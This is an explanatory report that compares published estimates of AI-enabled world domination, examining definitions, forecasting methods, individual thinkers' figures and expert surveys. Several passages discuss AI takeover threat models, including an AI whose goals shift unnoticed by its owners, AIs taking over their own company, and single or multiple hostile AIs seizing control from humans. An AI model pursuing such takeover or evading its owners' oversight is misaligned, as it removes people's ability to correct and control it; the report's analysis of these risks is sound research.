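# How likely is it that one company or country will dominate through AI? The published estimates compared

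## What the estimates measure

Forecasts of AI dominance estimate the chance that one company, one country or one AI system will gain lasting control over all others through advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and traders have given estimates for this and similar events, ranging from about 5% to 75%. Two people who answer 10% and 60% may disagree about what is likely to happen, but they may also have answered different questions.

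### The vocabulary

This report refers to two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open who rules and how, so a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced. A high probability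 of a singleton therefore doesn't imply a high probability of conquest, because it also covers singletons formed by federation or treaty.

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, as Katja Grace (2014) words it in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The term describes a capacity, and its holder may still not dominate the world. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

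Readers of Grace's summary argued over the nearest historical case, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb just after 1945. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can know whether the American advantage was decisive, because the United States did not try to use it this way.

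A unipolar outcome is a future in which one actor holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest. Writers differ on whether a hostile AI counts as an actor. The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* reserves "unipolar" for a nation that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. It classes an AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control against human wishes, as an "existential catastrophe", even if a single AI then rules everything. Under Bostrom's definition, that AI would be a singleton. A higher chance of this future can therefore raise one writer's estimate of single-actor control and lower another's.

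Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Fast usually means days to months and slow means years or longer, but definitions vary. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a more recent essay, calls months to years slow, so a two-year takeoff would be slow by its definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

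A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. Grace's summary gives historical gaps of a few months to a few years between leading projects and their followers. Leads are hard to measure, and Kokotajlo found that one of his own arguments had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas that only the leader has. He gives the example of two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the leader's ideas come from public research, the gap in time shrinks as everybody speeds up, because at ten times the pace the leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay a year ahead. But a six-month lead at ten times today's pace contains five years of progress at today's pace.

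### Five events that people run together

Talk of "winning the AI race" can refer to any of these:

1. A developer has the best public model today.
2. A developer builds AGI first.
3. A developer or country holds a lead of a given length, say six months.
4. It holds a decisive strategic advantage.
5. It uses that advantage to gain lasting dominance.

A hypothetical example shows how each can happen without the next. Company A tops every public ranking in March, but Company B has a stronger system in-house and uses it to build AGI in May. Company C builds AGI in June, so B's lead is one month. If C had taken a year instead, B would have had a longer lead, but other states would still have had armies and nuclear weapons that B could not disable. If B's government then took over the project and learned how to disarm every rival, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, but it could still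 choose not to use it.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story much like that last step. A nuclear-armed state reaches superintelligence first, then gives up its power and lets all humans have a roughly equal say in the future. The essay lists this story as multipolar, although it defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no nation has a decisive strategic advantage. Forecasters would classify this future differently depending on whether they followed the definition or the example.

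The step from a lead to dominance has had the most formal treatment. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and their hardware. He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, technology spread and the follower caught up. In others, deployment produced learning, profits paid for more hardware, and even a modest initial lead compounded until the follower could no longer compete. In this model, the length of a lead does not determine whether it turns into dominance. A rival that matches the leader's AI models may still fail to catch up economically, as a companion essay of the same title argues about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that its owners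 can control it. It covers only economic dominance, which falls short of the ability to take over the world.

Probabilities for the five events also add up differently. If anyone builds AGI, the contenders' chances of building it first must sum to 100% (ignoring ties), however evenly matched they are. Their chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage might sum to 5%, so a company could have a 40% chance of being first and almost no chance of dominating anyone. The last two events have a fixed order, because an actor must hold the advantage to use it, so the chance of dominance by this route cannot exceed the chance of gaining the advantage. The actor that gains the advantage need not have built AGI. Grace notes that large powers that see an intelligence explosion coming (a burst of AI progress driven by AI itself) may want to take control of the projects involved.

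Takeoff speed matters because it affects how large a gap in capability a lead in time produces. With a three-month lead and a one-month takeoff, the leader reaches superintelligence before the runner-up has begun its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead leaves the two nearly level. Between these cases, if progress accelerates, a second project may have started its takeoff and still be far behind when the first one finishes. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom's chapter gives other influences on the gap, including how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the leader or seize its winnings.

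### Four questions to ask of any estimate

To interpret an estimate, a reader needs to know first which of these events it describes, and then what condition it assumes, by what date the event must happen, and what method produced the number.

On forecasting platforms, a forecast estimates the probability of the event described in a question's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Metaculus, a platform that scores users' probabilities for accuracy, compares these criteria to a legal contract. When it settles a question, the criteria override any conflicting background text. If a question has "dominance" in its title but its criteria concern market share, the forecast is about market share.

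Conditions do more damage, because they tend to drop out when people repeat a number. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2040 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage by the same date. Suppose also that nobody can gain the advantage without AGI. Then

P(advantage) = P(AGI) × P(advantage, given AGI) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

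This forecaster could accurately publish either 20% or 12%. A reader comparing the two figures might think they came from people who disagree, though both express the same opinion. Another common condition is that humanity has survived, which excludes the futures in which AI kills everyone, including some in which a single AI rules. Metaculus accepts conditional forecasts but annuls them if the condition fails, so a conditional forecast is tested only if its condition comes true.

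An estimate depends on its deadline, so the same person can give 5% by 2030 and 50% by 2100 without contradiction. Estimates of dominance also depend on how long it has to last. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* requires a multipolar balance to hold until at least the end of the century. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever.

The way a question is asked can affect an estimate as much as what the respondents believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked by what year AI could match humans at all tasks, and by what year it could do so in all occupations. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks (1,714 responses) and by 2116 for occupations (774 responses). People asked for the probability by a fixed year also gave later forecasts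 than people asked for the year at a fixed probability. These questions were about AI's capabilities, on which the respondents are specialists, and there is little reason to think that answers about world domination would be less sensitive to how the question is asked.

### Credences, shares and prices

The simplest kind of estimate is a credence, which is one person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers model states of opinion with such subjective probabilities. A thinker who gives 30% is reporting how strongly they expect something. The figure may come from a model, or from a good deal of reading and a hunch.

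Surveys reduce many people's probability estimates to one figure, which can differ widely depending on how the answers are summarized. If five experts put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the median (the middle answer) is 10%, the mean is about 33%, and the share who think the event more likely than not is 40%. Readers can easily misremember "40% of experts expect it" as "experts put the chance at 40%".

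Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. Anyone can sign up and forecast, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. When there are few forecasters, the figure can jump for reasons unrelated to events in the world, so it is worth checking how many there are. In an example on the platform's help page, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. On a page that groups several outcomes, such as one for each company, Metaculus does not force the community predictions to sum to 100%.

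In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and observers read a price of 37 cents as a 37% chance. Polymarket, a large prediction market, displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, or the last traded price if those offers are more than 10 cents apart. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, the site shows 37% even if nobody has traded at that price.

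Economists dispute how closely a price tracks what traders believe. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) showed that if traders are indifferent to risk and too small to move the market, the price gives only a range for their average belief and no information about how widely they disagree. In a simple version where everyone stakes the same sum, a price of 20 cents means that a fifth of traders put the chance above 20% and the rest put it below, so their average could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found that the price is usually close to the average belief across a broad class of models. How close depends on how risk-averse traders are and how their beliefs are distributed.

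A prediction market is well calibrated if contracts priced at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and found that calibration varies by subject. A political contract priced at 70 cents on Kalshi a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out. That price was too close to 50%, whereas short-term weather prices were too far from it. Prices also tended to be too close to 50% when settlement was more than a month away.

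Most contenders in a race are outsiders, so very low prices need separate care. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what each purchase would have earned if held until the market settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar overall, though the margin of error included zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when every contract had equal weight, but it became a gain of 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and each event had equal weight. A 4-cent price may therefore overstate an outsider's chances, but the direction of the error depends on how the purchases are weighted.

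These checks are possible because hundreds of thousands of contracts have settled. Metaculus can likewise report that its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. There is no similar record for superintelligence, which has never arrived in the sense used in these forecasts. A 20% chance of a decisive strategic advantage therefore cannot be a count of how often one has followed from AGI. A good record on elections and interest rates is some reason to listen to a group of forecasters, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate here to the nearest percentage point.

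## Probabilities stated by individual thinkers

The writers who started the debate on AI dominance mostly stated their expectations in words, not numbers. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky called dominance, or the events leading to it, likely. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano disagreed with them and gave some percentages, though for narrower or related events. Only a few people have given a probability for something close to dominance itself.

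### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In his 2005 note on the singleton, Bostrom also stated a "singleton hypothesis" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He thought this "more likely true than not", which implies only that he put the probability above 50%. The hypothesis has no deadline and doesn't depend on AI. His main reason was that people have organised themselves in ever larger units over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international bodies. He expected surveillance, lie detection and AI to help a singleton form, and thought wider use of cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control.

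In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, because once an AI does much of the work of improving itself, each improvement speeds up the next, according to *Superintelligence 6*. A faster takeoff widens the gap between the first project and the second, which makes a decisive strategic advantage more probable. He also thought that a superintelligent machine with such an advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. One commenter on Grace's summary attributed this difference to attitudes to risk, arguing that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, while a machine indifferent to risk might take it. Grace's summaries give no percentage for any of these steps, so any figure labeled "Bostrom's probability" would be someone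 else's estimate.

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, debated the economist Robin Hanson on a shared blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that at some point "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He had in mind an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He was predicting that one system would pull away from all others, but the only probability attached to this prediction is "likely".

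### Hanson's "much less than one percent"

Participants in the debate called this sudden local explosion "foom". In a 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson defined it as a scenario in which a small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big improvement in the system's architecture. That improvement helps them find several more, while other teams improve much less. Within hours to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter, and in effect it takes over. Hanson recalled giving this a much lower probability than Yudkowsky did, but gave no figure.

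In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson called a version of the scenario implausible, at "much less than one percent probability overall". In his version, one project makes a large and sudden advance that improves a wide range of abilities, and keeps it secret. The AI also becomes an agent with its own goals, those goals change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice. Hanson argued that advances in technology are rarely large and sudden, rarely improve many abilities at once and rarely stay secret for long, so an advance with all three properties would be rarer still. He also thought that owners of a powerful and very profitable AI would test and monitor it heavily.

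Muehlhauser quotes an earlier passage from the book *The Age of Em* in which Hanson compares the scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot". Part of Hanson's evidence was that in 60 years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems performed.

A long list of requirements can have a tiny joint probability even if each one is plausible. If each of Hanson's six requirements had a 40% chance, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six would be 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. But a company could dominate the world with an obedient AI, without the AI's goals changing or its owners overlooking anything. If domination required only the large advance, its breadth and the secrecy, the same invented numbers would give 0.4³, or about 6%. Hanson's figure therefore can't be read as his estimate of the chance that a company or country will dominate.

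One forum user reported that Hanson saw about a 1% chance that a very small group's AI would grow from a millionth of the world economy or less to take over the world. That estimate excluded AI built by governments and large corporations. The same user reported a range of 1% to 50% for Hanson's estimate of existential risk from AI in general. Other users guessed that he would give 5% to foom, or 10% to 20% to a fast takeoff.

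### Christiano's objections and percentages

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissent to Grace's summary of Bostrom. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more from selling or leasing them than from using them alone, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he considered "conceivable" but "unlikely".

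In the comments he added that even a 10,000-fold jump would give the team only a modest share of world output. A 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom, though, that a very fast change in capability would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. He could also imagine a company becoming dominant through a sudden change in what resources are worth, though he thought this "not too likely". If AI research abruptly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

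Seven years later, Christiano gave percentages in a comment thread related to Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a series of written conversations about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected smooth progress, but he put about 30% on a fast takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four. He gave "maybe 10-20%" to the more extreme future that Yudkowsky expected, and similar probabilities to several other strange futures, including a singleton that stops economic growth before the economy ever doubles in four years.

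The singleton figure is the closest Christiano comes to estimating the chance of rule by one actor. It covers only a singleton that forms early and halts growth, not one that allows an economic boom or forms after it. His 30% is for a fast takeoff, which several countries could go through together.

### Kokotajlo's 30%, and the argument he withdrew

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the most detailed argument behind any of these numbers. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there would still be "a 30%+ chance" that a single project or a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. The estimate is conditional on a slow takeoff, has no deadline, and covers only the ability to dominate. Kokotajlo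 feared that an AI inside the leading project might take over the world, but he didn't expect a human group to do so. He thought a project that controlled its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

Kokotajlo applied Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, to war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest nation could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. On this view, a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world, but nobody ever had one. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about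 four months.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them, and can use everything public plus its own hoard. The leader therefore needs only a bigger hoard than any single rival. If the public pool holds 1,000 discoveries, and the leader has hoarded 50 and the runner-up 30, the leader works with 1,050 and the runner-up with 1,030, even if outsiders made nearly all of the public discoveries.

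The leader must also keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also did not think a shortage of money would force the leader to sell its secrets, because DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

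He then sketched a scenario in which the leading project begins a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. That range requires faster progress than he first assumed. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he needed.

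In the comments, Christiano criticized the economics. He argued that companies let others use their inventions because the income pays for more inventions, so a project that hoarded everything would soon have fewer than its ordinary competitors. If its technology were that much better, it could take over the world by selling products. A project with more computing power than everybody else combined would already account for a large share of world spending, and he thought "coalition of states" would then be a better name for it. The main disagreement was about companies, since Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

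Kokotajlo replied that investors had funded unprofitable AI projects for years. But he came to see that in an economy growing so fast, the backers of a project that sold nothing would soon be far poorer than everyone else. A government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy and spending the revenue on one secret project.

Other readers questioned the historical comparisons. One pointed out that the 30-year figure came from great powers, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the region's people and income and ruled it three years later, though he warned that he had not looked up the numbers. Another reader doubted that the German army of 1939 could have conquered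 the Europe of 1910, because Europe could not then have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep the army moving.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that none of these objections covered. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written around January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, and so had wrongly thought that the leader could easily keep its lead. For a leader that took most of its ideas from public research, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still held that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common.

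He has since withdrawn the main argument for his 2019 estimate of 30%, writing, "My original argument was wrong." He told a commenter that the corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion", but he didn't replace the 30% with another number.

In the review, Kokotajlo agreed with Christiano only in part. He still thought that a decisive advantage was possible in a slow takeoff, and "probably" more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one. (This 30% is a share of research, not his earlier probability.) He imagined such a company capturing the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by force, and he usually assumed that the company's own AIs had already taken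 over the company. But his attention had moved to points of no return, after which people can no longer change course, and to futures in which many AI systems turn on humans together.

In a later interview with Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described a world with one to five AI companies. Each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so about ten "minds" decide almost everything. That would be an extreme concentration of power, but with five companies it would not be unipolar, and he gave no probability for it. By 2026 he was recommending that the United States and China open their AI research to each other to avoid a race. He discussed this plan, called "AI 2040", on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

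### Anthis's 75%

The highest figure comes from the researcher Jacy Anthis, who gives a 75% probability to a "unipolar AI takeoff". He means that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes more powerful than any single government. The estimate is one of dozens, on a wide range of topics, in his *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021). Someone later created a market based on this claim on the prediction site Manifold.

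This definition requires less than a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence that could defeat the United States, but not the United States and China together, would qualify. Rival superintelligences could also appear later without making the prediction false. But the definition is stricter than most in requiring a single superintelligence, so a country that dominated the world with three different ones from the start wouldn't count. It doesn't specify whether anybody controls the AI, so it can cover both an AI takeover and a company that rules through its product. It also sets no deadline and doesn't require humanity to survive.

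The page has a changelog, which makes Anthis one of the few people whose number can be followed over time:

| Date | Unipolar takeoff | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 65% (unchanged) | 2062 to 2055 |
| February 2023 | 65% to 70% | 2055 to 2048 |
| November 2024 | 70% to 75% | 2048 to 2036 |
| March 2026 | 75% (unchanged) | 2036 to 2032 |

Anthis gives the same reason for both increases, "generally shortening AI timelines", and refers readers to his notes on AGI. In the February 2023 note, he writes that technical developments had if anything lengthened his forecast slightly, but that money, talent and attention were pouring into the field and people had begun to see an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In November 2024, he expected any slump in AI to be milder under Donald Trump than under a Democratic president, and he had also expected the hype to fade by then.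 He deliberately made the November 2024 change larger than the evidence warranted, because all his earlier changes had gone in the same direction.

Anthis doesn't explain why an earlier AGI should make a single superintelligence more likely. It may be because rivals and governments would have less time to react. A commenter once told Christiano that if he raised his chance of a singularity by 2030 from 15% to 50%, he should also expect a "more unipolar/local takeoff". But a race between two strong competitors, Microsoft and Google, also brings AGI closer, and each of them might build a superintelligence. Anthis's own estimates also show only a weak link, since his date for AGI moved by four years in March 2026 and his 75% didn't change.

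Anthis is also unusual in expecting one winner without expecting a very fast takeoff. He gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint between the "soft" and "hard" sides of the debate as it stood in 2021. If he holds this view alongside his 75% for a unipolar future, he must give at least 45% to both being true (70 + 75 − 100). Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would make a single winner more likely, so Anthis must have other reasons for expecting one. He doesn't explain them on his page, where he says at the top that he won't argue for the beliefs he lists.

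### The estimates in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* divides the future into unipolar outcomes, multipolar outcomes and existential catastrophe, which includes AI takeover. It leaves out the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence, which the author considers very unlikely, and gives about a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2031. The rest of the estimate depends on which outcome the leading project tries for and whether the attempt avoids catastrophe.

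| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, given the attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 7/12, about 58%, is the probability of catastrophe. Failed attempts at dominance account for 50 of those 58 percentage points. The author thinks that a country racing in secret would cut corners on safety, and that a unipolar project has more potential for misuse. On these numbers, the leading project is twice as likely to try for dominance as for a balance of power, but a lasting balance is more likely than successful dominance.

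The table has no row for a unipolar attempt that ends in a multipolar outcome, although the essay describes one. A nuclear-armed state secretly tries to gain a decisive advantage, the other nuclear powers find out, and under threat it joins a multinational project. If such reversals are common, the table understates the probability of multipolar outcomes, overstates how often unipolar attempts lead to catastrophe, or both.

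The word "multipolar" is also misleading when applied to the multinational project. In the essay's main example, the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development into one datacentre complex. They eventually build a single superintelligence that aims to please all their governments, whose wishes shape the rest of history. Many people would call this a world with one centre of power, and it could well be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. The author counts it as multipolar because no nation has an advantage over the others. The 25% therefore includes some futures with a single jointly run AI, but the author doesn't estimate how much of the 25% they make up.

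One commenter objected that the essay assumes AGI would give a country a decisive advantage before endangering everyone. The author replied that AI takeover was the most likely result, at about 58%. The author thought a human group would gain the advantage first only if it had a large secret lead and had also worked out how to control superintelligence, and called that combination unlikely.

### Who chooses to publish a number

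Some people publish many probabilities about AI but none for one company or country dominating. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave more than twenty in *My AI Opinions*, on subjects ranging from the date of AGI to a treaty between the United States and China. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

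Alexander's probability of a human dictatorship could be above 30%, because that figure leaves out dictatorships that turn out fine, and he thinks most successful coups probably would. He argues that a dictator with unlimited wealth and complete security would have no reason to be brutal except sadism. He worries more about a coup by a government than one by a company. He considers a corporate coup hard to carry out because the chief executive would need accomplices among the alignment and security staff. He compares it to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill his enemies through deliberate medical errors.

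Firm sceptics often give no numerical estimate. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, called it "extremely unlikely" that a single AI agent would gain control of the world, because specialised humans and AIs would outperform it in their own fields. An anonymous forum user gave a 90% probability that no single AI would dominate the far future, arguing that such dominance would be unstable. The user admitted to finding the idea dystopian and perhaps underestimating its likelihood for that reason.

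An average of the published numbers may be too high, because people who think dominance is likely may find the subject more urgent and publish more often. If 20 of 100 well-informed people put the chance of dominance at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%, their average is 14%. If half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second published their estimates, the average of those 14 estimates would be 37%, even though everyone reported honestly. Nobody knows how strong this effect is here, or whether it always pushes the average up, since writers may also withhold a high number for fear of looking foolish.

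Such a number is more useful as a record of one person's reasoning, provided the reasoning is published with it. Kokotajlo based his 30% on an argument detailed enough that he could find the step that failed. Anthis's changelog shows when he changed his mind, but it conflicts with his list on a closely related question. In the list, he puts 77% on a gap of less than a year between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, while in the changelog he puts 67% on a gap of at least a year. At most one of these can be his current view, and readers can't tell which because the page doesn't include his argument.

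## Surveys of AI researchers and policy experts

Surveys can reach people who would never publish an estimate themselves, although the organisers choose whom to invite and people can decline to answer. Three surveys have come close to asking for the probability that one company or country will dominate through AI, but none asked for it directly. Emerj, a market research firm, asked AI researchers whether future AIs would merge into one. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked specialists in AI risk how likely it was that a single hostile AI would be behind an AI catastrophe. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035.

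### Will AIs unite or stay separate?

Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* covers one question from interviews with 32 AI researchers who hold PhDs: will AI unite or fragment as it develops, and why? The article doesn't date the interviews, but they probably took place in 2020 or earlier, since some respondents expected superhuman AI in a period beginning in 2021.

In Emerj's survey, about 58% of respondents expected AI to stay fragmented, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered "neither" or "both". In a fragmented future, separate AIs would keep developing for different purposes and might compete. A united future is one where a single intelligence would direct the other AIs or the creation of new ones, a scenario Emerj compares to Bostrom's singleton.

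These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and not all 32 researchers seem to have answered. Of the possible totals up to 32, only 24 fits all the article's percentages, with 14 answers for fragmentation and five in each of the other groups. Even if these 24 people were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share expecting fragmentation could be between about 39% and 76%.

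Respondents who expected fragmentation most often cited competition. James Hughes thought that a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. Robin Hanson argued that coordination is very hard and that civilization won't learn to do it well enough in time. Others thought that AIs would communicate without merging, or that specialized programs would remain more useful than general ones. Roger Schank pointed out that most of the knowledge in a horse-betting program would not help it run a business.

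On the other side, Roman Yampolskiy expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and shared data, and so become one superintelligence. Igor Baikalov thought intelligent systems would want order and efficient use of resources. Eyal Amir came closest to predicting corporate dominance. He expected a single hub of data to win the market and small companies to fail, "leaving only large companies to play", which implies more than one.

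Emerj asked whether AI would be united or fragmented, which is different from asking who would dominate. Respondents would have to call the future fragmented if one country ruled the world with a thousand separate AIs, and united if rival governments agreed to let their AIs merge, even though none of those governments would dominate.

Emerj also compared the answers with how respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive. Those who expected "intelligence creep", a gradual build-up of improvements, mostly predicted fragmentation, and none predicted unity. This fits Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff lets rivals keep up, but the sample is tiny. If eight of the 24 expected intelligence creep, and the type of takeoff people expected was unrelated to whether they expected AIs to unite, all five "unite" answers would fall outside that group about 10% of the time. Answers in most of the other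 categories were fairly evenly split. Emerj thought too few people had predicted an intelligence explosion, or superhuman AI through copies of human brains, to draw conclusions about those groups.

### A single hostile AI as the cause of catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, meaning either human extinction or a future that falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have been. They gave a probability to each of five scenarios for how it had happened, and to "other scenarios".

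The authors named one scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes "sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little of what people value. This capability is much the same as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but here an AI holds it, and uses it. The other four scenarios were:

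- several AIs that have learned to seek influence take it from humans for good;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- humans fight a war that AI has made more likely or more destructive;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability for the Superintelligence scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, about the same as for each of the other four. The mean was higher, between 15% and 18%, because a few people gave very high answers, including at least one of 70% or more. A quarter of respondents gave it 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Answers were on average 13 percentage points from the mean, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option.

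Respondents had little confidence in these numbers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). They were also asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so fewer than 75 may have answered for this one.

The paper warned that its scenarios were not fully separate and that readers should treat the results with caution. For example, if several AIs sought influence and one then defeated the others, that could count as either the Superintelligence scenario or the one with several AIs. Two people who expected exactly the same events could therefore report different probabilities.

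The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad. One reader noticed that it included a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if someone had built one. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. Respondents who did realise it had to divide their probability among more kinds of catastrophe, which left less for a single hostile AI.

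The survey had no separate scenario for a company or country that dominates the world with AI it controls. Conquest might come under the war scenario, and a permanent dictatorship under misuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, illustrates these two scenarios with a country that presses its military advantage before others catch up, a regime that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. The survey covered only catastrophes, so it would not count a dominant power that ruled well.

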